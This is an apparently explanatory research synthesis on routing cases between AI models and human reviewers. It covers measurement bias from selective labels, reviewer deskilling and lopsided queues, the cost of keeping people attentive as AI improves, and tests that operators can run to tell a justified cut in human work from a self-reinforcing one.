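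D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting the problem as a consultant to a small-loans company. When an officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right, but there was no record when the officer had refused a loan that the model would have approved. He also notes that an operator can run a model on any past case to see what it would have done, but cannot do the same with a person. In deferral, this means that an operator can easily score the model on people's cases, but can score people on the model's cases only if somebody sends them those cases.

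Without further assumptions, the records only loosely constrain how accurate people would be on the whole stream. When people handle 40% of cases, they are right on 27.2% of all cases. They might have got all or none of the other 60% right, so their accuracy on the whole stream could be anything from 27.2% to 87.2%. When they handle 4%, the range is 2.4% to 98.4%. Their true accuracy on the whole stream is 80% throughout.

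Bounds of this kind are sometimes tight enough to settle a question. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which judges at bail hearings saw an algorithm's risk assessment in randomly chosen cases. In 89 of the 943 hearings without the assessment, the judge required cash bail where the algorithm would have recommended release. Either the judge or the algorithm was wrong in each of these 89 hearings, but we can't tell which from the records. On their own, these hearings leave a range about 19 percentage points wide for the difference between the two error rates. By combining both groups of hearings, Ben-Michael and colleagues still concluded that the algorithm alone would have made more errors than judges in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime. Giving judges the assessment did not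 measurably change their error rate.

To get a single number instead of a range, an analyst has to assume something about the cases that people did not see. The usual method weights each case by the inverse of its chance of reaching a person. Suppose the router in the example sends people every case with *d* above 0.6 and a random tenth of the easier ones. People score 68% on the hard cases and 88% on the easy ones, so their raw score is 70.6%. Counting each easy case ten times gives 0.4 × 68% + 0.6 × 88% = 80%, which is their true accuracy on the whole stream.

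Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, set out two requirements for such weighting. First, among cases with the same recorded features, whether the outcome is known must be unrelated to what the outcome would be. Second, every kind of case must have some chance of selection, a condition called overlap. They add that this matters legally because the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, and a figure computed only from observed outcomes may lead to the wrong conclusion about whether a system meets that requirement.

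In bail and lending, the first requirement is doubtful because judges and loan officers notice things that nobody writes down. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring these unrecorded factors leads to misleading evaluations. The requirement is easier to meet in deferral, because software chooses the cases using only the data it has on file. An operator who logs the router's inputs and scores knows exactly how each case was selected. This advantage disappears if reviewers can skip posts they dislike, supervisors reassign work by hand, or users' appeals send extra cases to people.

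A router with a fixed cutoff creates no overlap because it never sends people an easy case, and no weight can make up for the missing cases. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) makes a similar point about human decision-makers. Overlap is rarely a reasonable assumption there, because cases that experts find obvious always get the same treatment. Randomly sending people some easy cases would create overlap, but Palomba and colleagues regard random deferral as impractical or unethical. That objection seems strongest where a random choice could give a case to the worse decision-maker. In the example, sending an easy case to a person takes reviewing time but does not make the answer less likely to be right.

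Failing that, an analyst can fit a curve to people's accuracy on the cases they did receive and extend it to the rest. When people receive 40% of cases, their accuracy falls steadily from 76% at the cutoff to 60% on the hardest cases, and extending that straight line gives the correct 80% for the whole stream. This works only because the example assumes that accuracy falls in a straight line as cases get harder. If, say, careless slips kept people's accuracy on easy cases from rising above 90%, the extended line would overestimate it, and the analyst couldn't tell from the data. When people receive only 4% of cases, their accuracy varies by just 1.6 points across the whole queue, so the estimated slope would be mostly noise.

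The adjustment also has to use a measure of how difficult cases are for people. The model's confidence is the easiest measure to obtain, but it reflects what is hard for the model. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) notes that people can draw on information the model lacks. A post that the model classifies with low confidence may therefore be obvious to a reviewer who knows the context.

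The mix of cases in the queue also changes. Pesenti and colleagues tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, looking for a condition that made up about 3% of the training images. When the model kept 90% of all cases, the methods deferred between 38% and 48% of the images showing the condition. A reviewer who is right on 95% of normal scans and 75% of scans that show the condition would score 94.4% if 3% of the scans show it and 91% if 20% do. An analyst who adjusted for a single difficulty score could miss this effect. Pesenti and colleagues also found that a lopsided queue makes people actually perform worse, in addition to the effect of the case mix on their score.

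### Routers that estimate accuracy case by case

A router that follows the optimal rule avoids the error if its estimates are good. For each case in the example, it subtracts the cost of deferring from the human's expected accuracy, 1 − 0.4*d*, and compares the result with the model's, 1 − 0.5*d*, so it always places the cutoff at *d* = 0.6. People's 68% accuracy on their queue doesn't affect the cutoff, because the router never uses that number.

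The problem returns if the router corrects these estimates with a single overall score. Suppose it has both formulas but, to allow for fatigue, multiplies people's estimated accuracy by the ratio of their recent score to an expected 80%. When it defers 40% of cases, the ratio is 68/80, or 0.85. The router now rates people at 51% on the hardest cases, where the model scores 50%. That one-point lead is less than the six points needed to justify deferring, so the router stops deferring altogether. The mistake is using 80%, which is what people would score on the whole stream. On the hardest 40% of cases, people whose skill hasn't changed should score 68%. With that expectation, the ratio is 1 and the estimates stay the same.

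Mou and colleagues' recurrent network could make a subtler version of this mistake. Because its input includes the cases as well as the expert's recent results, it could in principle learn that an error on a hard case is weak evidence about the expert's condition. But the simulated experts were equally accurate on easy and hard cases at any given moment, so training would not have taught it this. With a real reviewer, it might well mistake errors on a run of hard cases for signs of tiredness.

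Estimates can also be too coarse. The system that Saketos and colleagues studied keeps a separate estimate of the model's accuracy for each level of confidence, so changes in how many cases fall at each level don't distort its estimates. If a router estimated people's accuracy in the same way, its estimates would still be wrong if cases at the same confidence level became harder for people, for example because new coded language had spread. People also no longer see the cases that the model keeps, so the router's estimates of how they would do on those cases still come from its original training data, however old that is.

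Even when the router estimates human performance correctly, a small error in its estimate of the model's performance has a large effect on the human share. In the example, people lead the model by at most 10 points and each human decision carries a 6-point penalty, so the net advantage of using a person is at most 4 points. If the router overrates the model by 2 points on every case, the cutoff moves from *d* = 0.6 to *d* = 0.8 and the human share halves to 20%. If it overrates the model by 4 points, people get no cases.

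## How routing changes the reviewers themselves

The router can also cause a real decline in reviewers' accuracy. It takes away their practice, and it can send them a mix of cases that distorts their judgement or leave them monitoring a model that is almost never wrong. Better scoring doesn't help, because even a perfect measurement would show the same decline.

### Skill and delegation as linked equations

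Huang and Vishnoi's model of a person who relies more on AI whenever it seems to do better follows two quantities, both between 0 and 1. Skill, θ, is how well the person does a type of task alone, where 1 is the best possible performance and 0 is the level to which skill drifts without practice. Delegation, *p*, is the fraction of tasks the person gives to the AI. The AI's own skill, *a*, stays fixed. The rates of change are

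> skill: θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − *p*)(1 − θ) − Δ*p*θ]
>
> delegation: κ*p*(1 − *p*) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − *a*)²]

In the first equation, (1 − *p*)(1 − θ) is what the person learns from doing tasks and getting feedback on their errors. It is large when they do many tasks themselves and still have much to learn. Δ*p*θ is the skill they lose by not practising, and Δ sets how fast they lose it. In the second equation, (1 − θ)² is the person's expected error and (1 − *a*)² is the AI's. Delegation rises when the person's error is larger than the AI's and falls when it is smaller, at a speed set by κ. The factors in front of the brackets keep both quantities between 0 and 1 and slow any change near those limits.

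Suppose first that delegation never changes, perhaps because an employer has set it. Skill then settles where learning and loss cancel out:

> θ = (1 − *p*) / (1 − *p* + Δ*p*)

With Δ = 2, a person's skill ends at 0.82 if they delegate 10% of tasks, 0.5 if they delegate a third, and 0.05 if they delegate 90%. A person below their final level learns faster than they forget, and a person above it does the opposite, so people who delegate the same fraction end at the same skill wherever they start. Keeping skill at a target level therefore requires the person to do a minimum share of the tasks themselves.

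When delegation responds to performance, there is no longer a single outcome. Huang and Vishnoi use an AI skill of 0.5, Δ = 2 and κ = 3 as default values. Apart from the extremes, the only point where both quantities stand still has a skill equal to the AI's, 0.5, and a delegation of

> *p* = (1 − *a*) / (1 − *a* + Δ*a*) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 1) = 1/3

This balance is unstable. If the person's skill slips to 0.48, the AI does slightly better than they do, so they delegate more, practise less and slip further. If it rises to 0.52, they delegate less, practise more and pull further ahead. In the long run the person either does everything at full skill or delegates everything and keeps only the default skill. Mathematicians call the balance point a saddle because a few paths lead into it and all the others bend away towards one of these two outcomes.

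The paths that lead into the saddle form the boundary between the two outcomes. Huang and Vishnoi prove that this boundary is a single curve that never falls as skill rises, so more skilled people can delegate more without crossing it. With the default values, a person who starts with a skill of 0.4, a little below the AI's, ends with full skill if they begin by delegating 20% of their tasks, but with the lowest skill if they begin at 30%. At any skill short of perfect, a high enough level of delegation starts the decline.

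### Why a better AI makes the low-skill outcome more likely

The AI's skill appears only in the delegation equation. A better AI outperforms the person for longer, so the person keeps delegating more and gets less practice when practice could have closed the gap. The boundary shifts down, and some people who would have recovered no longer do. If the AI's skill in the example is 0.6, the person who starts at a skill of 0.4 and delegates 20% now ends with the lowest skill.

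The decline is also easy to miss because performance can improve at first. Huang and Vishnoi compare how a person who starts out worse than the AI performs with and without it. With the AI, the person may do better for a while but always does worse from some point on. In their simulations, that point comes much later when the AI is better.

This second result depends heavily on the model's assumption that anyone who practises enough reaches perfect skill, which means a person without AI eventually overtakes any imperfect AI. If people's skill levels off below the AI's, as it probably does for some kinds of post, then handing those posts over doesn't reduce accuracy even in the long run. But people lose the ability to notice the AI's errors, and the model leaves this out.

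Huang and Vishnoi call their model stylised and say it describes the general shape of the process. They have not fitted it to data, and its default values are illustrative. The two outcomes remained when they varied the assumptions, for example by adding noise to the comparison between person and AI or by giving the person several skills, though for many of the variants the evidence is simulation rather than proof. In one variant, the person misjudges the AI's skill, and overestimating it has the same effect as a better AI. A router makes that mistake when it compares reviewers' scores on hard cases with the AI's score on all cases.

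In another variant, the person learns by studying the AI's answers, which makes the low-skill outcome less severe. If this learning is as strong as the decay, the person's skill settles at half the AI's level. Moderators in a deferral system get little of that benefit because they don't see the posts the model decides.

### Adapting the model to a router

The person in the model chooses how much to delegate, and all their tasks are alike. A router makes the choice for its reviewers, and it sorts cases by difficulty, so it need not end at all or nothing. To see what changes, take the earlier example in which the model is right with probability 1 − 0.5*d* on a case of difficulty *d*, and a human decision must add at least 6 points of accuracy. Let people be right with probability 1 − *b*·*d*, so that *b* is their error rate on the hardest case. The router sends them every case on which their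 lead, (0.5 − *b*)*d*, is at least 0.06, which gives a human share of

> *s* = 1 − 0.06 / (0.5 − *b*)

At *b* = 0.40 the share is 40%, as before. Now let *b* depend on practice. For every 10 points of human share that people lose, their error rate on the hardest case rises by 1 point in the weak version and 2 points in the strong version. In both versions, *b* is 0.40 at a share of 40%. The router has the exact value of *b*. At each update, it sets the share that is best for people's current skill, and their skill then adjusts to the new share.

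| Update | Weak effect, starting at 38% | Strong effect, starting at 38% | Strong effect, starting at 42% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.0% | 38.0% | 42.0% |
| 3 | 39.6% | 36.0% | 43.0% |
| 6 | 39.9% | 30.1% | 44.3% |
| 9 | 40.0% | 0% | 45.6% |
| Long run | 40% | 0% | 50% |

If losing cases has only a weak effect on reviewers' skill, a small dip in their share of cases corrects itself. If the effect is strong, a 40% share is a tipping point, and people end up with either half the cases or none. Around 40%, one more point of human error on the hardest cases makes the router cut the human share by more than 6 points. The cuts shrink and stop if a cut of that size raises human error by less than a point, but they keep growing if it raises error by more.

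In the strong version, the team is right on 79.5% of cases when people decide half of them, and on 75% when they decide none. After subtracting a 6-point penalty for each human decision, having people decide half is still better by 1.5 points. The router that ends at zero had perfect estimates and always sent people the best share of cases for their skill at the time, but it did not account for how its routing would change that skill.

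The numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how much moderators' error rates rise when their share of cases falls. An operator could get a first estimate by giving the same cases to teams whose workloads had changed by different amounts and comparing their error rates. The speed of the decline is just as uncertain. The example assumes that reviewers' skill adjusts fully between router updates, but if reviewers take a year to lose skill and the router updates every week, the decline will continue long after the cut that started it.

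### When the queue is lopsided

Reviewers can also do worse without losing practice, because of the other cases in their queue. Pesenti and colleagues first showed that deferral methods tend to send human reviewers cases from whichever class was rare in the training data. They removed most examples of one class from the training set, retrained three deferral methods, and let the model decide 90% of the cases. When the task was to sort photographs of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth", the reduced class rose from about half of the human queue to about 90% with two of the methods, and from 46% to 67% with the third. With hateful tweets, it rose from about half to about 90% with all three. A model that has seen few examples of a class is unsure about it, so it defers those cases.

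They then tested how such a queue affects people. They recruited 300 people online and kept the 226 who had left the browser tab at most once. Each participant sorted 150 galaxy images as smooth or non-smooth. All the images came from one pool that a deferral method had passed on, and the researchers had removed unclear ones. One group got equal numbers of each class, a second got 90% smooth galaxies, and a third got 90% non-smooth ones. Nobody learned during the task whether their answers were right.

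| Queue | Accuracy on smooth images | Accuracy on non-smooth images | Accuracy on all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half smooth | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| 90% non-smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

The two figures marked "about" are calculated from the other columns. Participants did worst on whichever class filled their queue. The overall difference between the groups (the main effect of condition) was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.735), but the interaction between group and class was (*p* < 0.001). The last column shows a gap of about 10 points mainly because people in a lopsided queue spend most of their time on the class they get wrong more often. If both classes count equally, the three groups score about 75%, 74% and 72%. So people in the lopsided groups could tell the two kinds of galaxy apart about as well as the others could, but differed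 in which answer they leaned towards.

We can calculate from the table that participants whose images were 90% smooth called only about 57% of them smooth, while those whose images were 90% non-smooth called about 60% of them non-smooth. Both groups answered as though they expected something closer to an even split. Pesenti and colleagues connect this with the test-taker's effect, the tendency of students who have just ticked "B" several times in a row to doubt the next "B". In the lopsided groups, but not the balanced one, switching to the other answer was more likely to be wrong after a longer run of identical answers. This analysis was exploratory, so it supports the explanation but doesn't settle it.

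Earlier research on visual search would have predicted the opposite. When a target appears in no more than about 10% of images, people miss it more often and decide faster that it is absent. Pesenti and colleagues cite studies that found this prevalence effect in airport security screeners and in breast cancer screening. It reduces accuracy on the rare class, whereas the galaxy study found reduced accuracy on the common one. One possible reason for the difference is that screeners know weapons are rare and come to expect none, while the galaxy participants didn't know what mix to expect and got no feedback that would have taught them. Searching a cluttered image for a small object is also a different task from judging the shape of a single object.

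In deferral, the direction of the error therefore depends on what reviewers expect. A router that defers rare cases more often than common ones may reduce the prevalence effect. In Pesenti and colleagues' chest X-ray test, images showing the condition would have made up roughly 12% to 16% of the human queue, against 3% of the whole stream, if they were as common in the test set as in the training set. But a reviewer who doesn't know that the queue is enriched may not believe that it contains so many positives. Pesenti and colleagues suggest the simple remedy of telling reviewers that the cases they receive may be unevenly distributed, but they did not test it.

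They also describe how reviewers could learn a bad habit from their queue. If a baggage router mostly defers harmless pointed objects, because those confuse the model, the screener could learn to wave pointed objects through and then miss a knife.

The galaxy study lasted one sitting and used members of the public, so it is weak evidence about moderators who work through the same queue for months and can learn its make-up. It shows that a change in the mix of cases can lower a group's measured accuracy by about 10 points with almost no loss of ability. A router that treated this drop as a loss of skill would send the group less work, which would cause the real loss of skill that the path-dependence model describes.

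### Why attention gets more expensive as the model improves

Someone who checks a model's decisions can lean on its answer, unlike someone who decides a deferred case alone. As the model improves, the checker gains less from looking closely. Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of their work, the pay needed to keep people consistently watching rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable. A rational manager may then limit the use of AI, trust it entirely and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

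Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, give a general version of the result. In their model the AI makes an error with some probability *r*, and a worker who exerts effort *e*, between 0 and 1, catches it with a probability that grows with *e*. The employer can't see the effort, only whether the final answer is right. Take the simplest case, in which the worker catches an error with probability *e*, effort costs them *e*²/2, and they get a bonus *B* for each correct answer. One more unit of effort makes the answer right only in the fraction *r* of tasks where the AI was wrong, so it earns the worker *B* × *r*. The worker therefore chooses

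> *e* = *B* × *r*

To get half effort from reviewers, the employer must pay a bonus of 0.5/*r* per correct answer, where *r* is the AI's error rate. If the AI errs on one task in ten, the bonus is 5. If it errs on one in a hundred, the bonus is 50, although the effort costs the reviewer only 0.125 in the same units.

Yin and colleagues prove that under any scheme that pays only for observed accuracy, the required payment grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection. This includes schemes that spot-check a random sample or pay workers for agreeing with one another. The researchers propose planting errors instead. Suppose the AI's answer is deliberately wrong on one task in twenty, and the worker gets 10 for each planted error they correct. The worker again chooses half effort, and the bonuses cost the employer an average of 0.25 per task, however good the AI is. This works only as long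 as workers can't recognise the planted tasks.

The theory assumes that people weigh all effort against pay, which leaves out professional pride and the fear of blame. But an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua is consistent with the theory. According to Ethan Mollick's account, quoted by Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*, 181 professional recruiters each assessed 44 job applications for mathematical ability, and those who had a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those who had a poorer one or none. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a related theoretical result by Lu and Tomlin that giving managers a demand-prediction tool may reduce their own forecasting effort.

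Deferral partly avoids this problem. The Wharton summary recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know where to look, and a good router picks out those cases for them. The problem returns when the operator asks reviewers to check a sample of the decisions the model didn't defer, which are the ones it is most likely to have got right. If the model is right on 99% of them, a reviewer who approves everything scores 99% on the operator's records without catching any errors.

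### The colonoscopy study

There is little direct evidence that working with AI reduces professional skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study that showed it, which Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025. They studied doctors who use colonoscopies to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. Four centres in Poland had introduced software that spots possible growths during colonoscopies, but the doctors still did some without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with unassisted ones from the three months after.

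Before exposure to AI, the 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 30% lower after exposure to AI (odds ratio 0.69). HMP Global Learning Network quotes the researchers' conclusion that the result suggests "a negative effect on endoscopist behaviour".

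The size of the drop is worrying, but the study's design is weak. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors or patients, and two three-month periods in one country may differ in season, in who came for screening or in how the clinics were run. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, who warned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. In the study's analysis, people aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of an adenoma being found, so a different mix of patients can change the detection rate even if the doctors' skill stays the same. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but this case-mix problem may remain if other factors decided which patients still had a procedure without AI. Because nobody knows how many adenomas the doctors missed, a lower detection rate could mean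 less skill or fewer adenomas.

Rogelberg (2025) reports in *Fortune* that Romańczyk found the result surprising and thought over-reliance on AI was part of the reason. That seems more plausible than forgetting. The doctors were experienced and kept doing colonoscopies throughout, so in three months they are more likely to have got used to waiting for a prompt than to have lost the ability to recognise a growth. If so, the study applies more to people who work alongside AI than to reviewers with their own queue, who never get a prompt. Reviewers under deferral risk forgetting how to judge the cases the model keeps, because they get no practice on them.

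Later work on colonoscopy is less pessimistic. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's result a reassuring signal for AI-assisted colonoscopy. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a prospective trial that compared doctors of differing experience, which the Polish study could not do. Yuichi Mori also co-authored the Polish study.

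Huang and Vishnoi cite experiments outside medicine, on writing, programming and school mathematics, in which people did better with AI but then worse on a later test without it, though the effects varied from person to person. Much of this research is on students and novices, and it gives clearer evidence that people failed to develop skills than that they lost skills they already had.

### Whether harder cases build skill

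Deferral might also make people better reviewers. Pesenti and colleagues cite an experiment by Patrick Hemmer and colleagues (2023) in which people who worked on cases that an AI had deferred felt more capable and more satisfied than people who got randomly chosen cases. They also cite it as evidence that a person and a model can perform better together, through deferral, than either does alone. Confident, satisfied reviewers are probably more likely to stay in the job. But feeling capable during an experiment doesn't show that skill will grow, or even last, over months of such work.

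The argument that hard cases teach more comes from educational theory. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva et al., 2026) builds on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn most when someone more skilled helps them with tasks just beyond what they can do alone. In its account, a trainee improves by taking on tasks at the right level, gaining knowledge, and gradually doing the same tasks with less help. The paper proposes a framework for medical training and reports no data of its own.

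If it is right, a moderator who decides 100 hard posts a week may learn more than one who decides 300 mixed ones. The path-dependence model can put a number on how much more they would need to learn. Suppose each case a person still handles teaches *v* times as much as an ordinary one. With fixed delegation and Δ = 2, the skill they end up with is

> θ = *v*(1 − *p*) / (*v*(1 − *p*) + 2*p*)

A person who delegates a third of their ordinary work to the model keeps a skill of 0.5. If they delegate two thirds and the remaining cases are ordinary, their skill would fall to 0.2. Each remaining case would have to teach four times as much as an ordinary one to keep it at 0.5. At 90% delegation, each would have to teach 18 times as much. If hard cases teach somewhat more than ordinary ones, that could make up for a modest cut in work, but probably not for the near-total cuts some operators plan.

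Reviewers learn from hard cases only under certain conditions, which deferral often fails to provide. Cases that are hard for the model may be trivial for the reviewer or far too difficult. Pesenti and colleagues cite Banerjee and colleagues' argument that the model gives no help on the cases it passes on, so the person faces the hardest ones alone, without the more skilled partner that Vygotsky's theory calls for. Learning also needs feedback, which drives all the improvement in Huang and Vishnoi's model. A moderator whose decision becomes the official answer may never find out that it was wrong. In the galaxy study, where nobody got feedback, accuracy stayed flat over the 150 images in every group.

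New reviewers are the most exposed. Tsim and colleagues distinguish deskilling (losing an ability through disuse) from never-skilling (failing to acquire it) and mis-skilling (learning something wrong and taking it for competence). A moderator who joins after the model has taken the easy posts starts on the ones that confuse everybody, without having seen the thousands of plain cases that show what normal looks like. Huang and Vishnoi's boundary also leaves beginners little room to delegate. With the default values, a person with a skill of 0.4 can begin by delegating up to about 24% of the work and still reach full skill. At a skill of 0.2, the limit is about 7%, and a router that treats newcomers like everyone else will exceed it on the first day.

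## Telling a justified shift from a self-reinforcing one

If the share of cases sent to humans falls from 40% to 30% in three months, the cause may be a better model, weaker reviewers, an outdated estimate or harder cases. The checks below distinguish these explanations and are listed in the order an operator should do them.

### Why the dashboard looks fine

A typical dashboard shows team accuracy, cost, delay and people's measured accuracy. In the earlier example of two years of cuts, the first cut lowered team accuracy by only 0.65 points. An operator who audits 2,000 random decisions a quarter has a margin of error of about 1.8 points either way, so they can't tell the drop from sampling error. Detecting it reliably would take about 64,000 audited decisions per quarter.

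The other figures on the dashboard seem to support the cut, but none of them measures how well reviewers would have done on the cases they no longer decide. With 10,000 cases a day, reviewers now decide 1,000 fewer, which saves money and shortens the queue. Their measured accuracy also falls, from 68% to 66%, because the remaining cases are harder.

Before going further, the operator should still check how many cases people decide. If a wave of spam adds 10,000 easy posts a day to an existing 10,000 and the model handles all the new ones, the human share halves from 40% to 20%, but reviewers still decide 4,000 posts a day. They get as much practice as before, and the router gets as much evidence. The remaining checks are for when the number of human decisions has fallen along with the share.

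### How old the evidence is

Next, the operator should list how many answers each human estimate is based on and the date of the latest one. A reviewer with 16 correct answers out of 20 has a measured accuracy of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. With 160 out of 200, it runs from 74% to 85%, which is still wide compared with the gaps that routers act on.

The list has to be as detailed as the router's estimates. A team may have given 5,000 recent answers overall but only six on sarcastic posts in Amharic. If the router keeps a separate estimate for those posts, it decides who gets them based on those six answers. The age of the answers matters too, because both reviewers and posts change. An estimate that has stayed exactly the same for weeks while the router kept using it is a warning sign, since new answers would have moved it at least slightly.

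If the router's evidence about human performance is old or sparse, people may now be better or worse than its estimate. Even recent, plentiful evidence isn't enough to show how good they are, because all of it may come from hard cases.

### Testing people and the model on the same cases

The most informative check uses probe cases, which are randomly chosen cases that an operator gives people to measure or maintain their skill. Huang and Vishnoi propose a similar way to test their model of delegation and skill, in which people do randomly chosen tasks without AI and the AI is measured on its own. They point out that a person's skill can't be worked out from the tasks they did themselves if those tasks were not a random selection.

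The probe cases should come from the kinds of cases that people decided before the human share fell, including those the model now keeps. The operator can find them by running the old version of the router on today's stream. A sample from the current human queue would measure people only on the cases they still receive, so it couldn't show whether the other cases should have moved to the model. A sample of the whole stream would include many easy cases that nobody proposes to give back to people. In the earlier example, the probe cases should come from the hardest 40%, where people are right 68% of the time and the model 60%.

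People should answer probe cases before they see the model's output. Suppose they see it first and adopt the model's answer in half of the cases where they would have disagreed. Their measured accuracy falls from 68% to 64%, and their lead over the model from 8 points to 4. The operator would conclude that people add little, even though showing them the output first had halved their lead. Mixing the probe cases unmarked into the ordinary queue also helps, since reviewers may try harder when they know they are being tested.

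The right answers should come from a source other than the model or the reviewers in the test. For a forecast, that source is the outcome. For content moderation, it might be a panel from outside the team.

### How many cases the test needs

When people and the model are both right or both wrong on a case, that case doesn't affect the gap between them. Only the cases where exactly one of them is right do. Let *D* be the fraction of such cases and *g* the gap in accuracy. The usual approximation for the number of cases is

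> *n* ≈ 7.85 × (*D* − *g*²) / *g*²

The factor 7.85 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none and an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting a real gap of size *g*.

If people and the model make their errors independently, only the people are right on 0.68 × 0.40 = 27.2% of cases and only the model is right on 0.60 × 0.32 = 19.2%. So *D* is 0.464, *g* is 0.08, and *n* is about 560. A team that still decides 400 cases a day could get through that many in less than two working days. With only 100 cases, the test would miss the gap almost four times out of five, so finding no difference in a small test is weak evidence that there is none.

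People's errors and the model's are rarely independent. A blurred image or an ambiguous joke may mislead both, while people may do well on cases that need local knowledge the model lacks. The table shows how the required number changes with the overlap, holding accuracies at 68% and 60%.

| Overlap of errors | Both wrong | Exactly one right | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| They never err on the same case | 0% | 72% | about 875 |
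| Independent errors | 13% | 46% | about 560 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 24% | 24% | about 280 |
| People err only where the model also errs | 32% | 8% | about 100 |

Shared errors therefore make the gap easier to detect. In a two-way decision such as remove or keep, *D* is how often people and the model disagree. The operator can measure it on the first 100 cases without knowing the right answers, then adjust the size of the test.

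Correlation between cases increases the number of probe posts the operator needs. If the posts arrive in groups of five near-copies of the same meme, and the difference between people's and the model's performance on one copy has a correlation of 0.2 with the difference on another, the operator needs 1.8 times as many posts, or about 1,000. A reviewer's errors can also cluster in time, for example when they are tired. When Mou and colleagues tested their router on annotators' real answers, they allowed for this by resampling the answers in blocks of ten consecutive trials.

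A test with 560 cases can show that people are better than the model, but not that they are better by enough. With a measured lead of 8 points, the 95% interval runs from about 2.4 to 13.6. If a human decision is worthwhile only when it adds 6 points, the operator would need about 9,000 cases to show with the same confidence that the lead exceeds 6 points. Most operators will have to decide with less certainty than this, and they will have to consider again how many probe cases to pay for when they set a floor.

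### When the truth is itself a human judgement

In moderation, the third source is usually another person, who also makes mistakes. If this judge gets a random 10% of two-way decisions wrong, people's measured accuracy falls from 68% to 64.4% and the model's from 60% to 58%. The gap shrinks from 8 points to 6.4, so the test needs about 880 cases instead of 560.

The operator can estimate the judge's error rate by having two judges decide the same cases. If each is wrong on 10% of cases and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 18%. The operator can then divide the measured gap of 6.4 points by 0.8 to recover the true gap of 8 points. Using the majority vote of three such judges lowers the error rate to about 3%, and the test then needs about 630 cases.

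These corrections fail if the judge tends to make the same mistakes as one side. If the judge has seen the model's answer and wrongly accepts it in 15% of the cases where only the reviewer was right, people's 8-point lead disappears. If the judge instead comes from the reviewers' team and wrongly sides with them in 15% of the cases where only the model was right, the lead grows to almost 14 points. Checking whether two judges agree doesn't reveal the problem, because judges who make the same mistake will agree.

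Judges should therefore decide without seeing either answer. In a two-way decision, cases where people and the model agree don't affect the gap, so the operator can save work by sending judges only the cases where they disagree, about 260 of the 560, plus a few agreed cases so that judges can't assume every case is a dispute. Where the rules are contested, as with satire about a religious group, two careful judges may disagree without either being wrong. The test then measures whether people or the model agree more with this panel, so the operator should repeat it with a different panel before cutting the human share.

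### Comparing reviewers with their own past

The paired test shows whether people or the model do better now. To find out whether people have become weaker, the operator must compare their current answers with a baseline from before their share of cases fell. Some routing methods already provide this baseline. Mozannar and Sontag's, for example, needs the expert's answer to every training case. The operator can put those cases back into the queue, preferably for reviewers who haven't seen them before. Slang and policies change, so the operator should drop cases whose right answer is now different.

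The mix of cases has to be the same both times, or the retest could show a false decline like the one that lopsided queues produced in the galaxy experiment. To detect a fall from 68% to 64%, the operator also needs about 2,200 answers from each period, a realistic number for a team but rarely for one person.

Attention checks, which some operators already have, are no substitute because they can't detect a moderate loss of accuracy. Mou and colleagues found nine image annotators who had passed the dataset's official checks, yet whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of their session. Some of these falls may be due to chance, because the dataset covers 2,571 annotators, each with only about 100 images per half.

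Reviewers' accuracy can decline for reasons other than the router. If it fell before their workload did, something else started the decline, such as staff turnover or a new policy. If it fell afterwards, and fell more in teams that lost more work, the routing is a likely cause.

With several rounds of such data, an operator could try to forecast where the team is heading. Huang and Vishnoi show how to fit their equations, using an invented dataset of four periods with 50 tasks each. The person delegates 20%, 24%, 30% and then 38% of the tasks, and their skill falls from 0.70 to 0.60, while the AI's skill is 0.80. Huang and Vishnoi use the changes between periods to estimate how fast skill decays and how fast delegation responds. The fitted model puts the balance point at a delegation of about 10% when the person is as skilled as the AI. This person is less skilled than the AI and delegates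 20% even in the first period, so they are on the side that leads to low skill.

The forecast depends on the skill estimates, which are very noisy at this scale. In the example, the person did 40 tasks alone in the first period. If each task were scored as right or wrong, the standard error of the first skill estimate would be about 0.075, almost four times the drop from 0.70 to 0.68 used in the fit. Huang and Vishnoi present the procedure as an illustration of how to test their theory, and an operator should not base staffing decisions on 50 tasks per period.

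### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Evidence behind the human estimate | People against the model on the same cases | People against their baseline | Is the cut justified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better model | Recent and plentiful | People's lead has shrunk or gone, and the new model beats the old one | No change | Yes |
| Weaker people | Recent and plentiful | People's lead has shrunk or gone, and the model is no better than before | Lower | For now, but the cause needs fixing |
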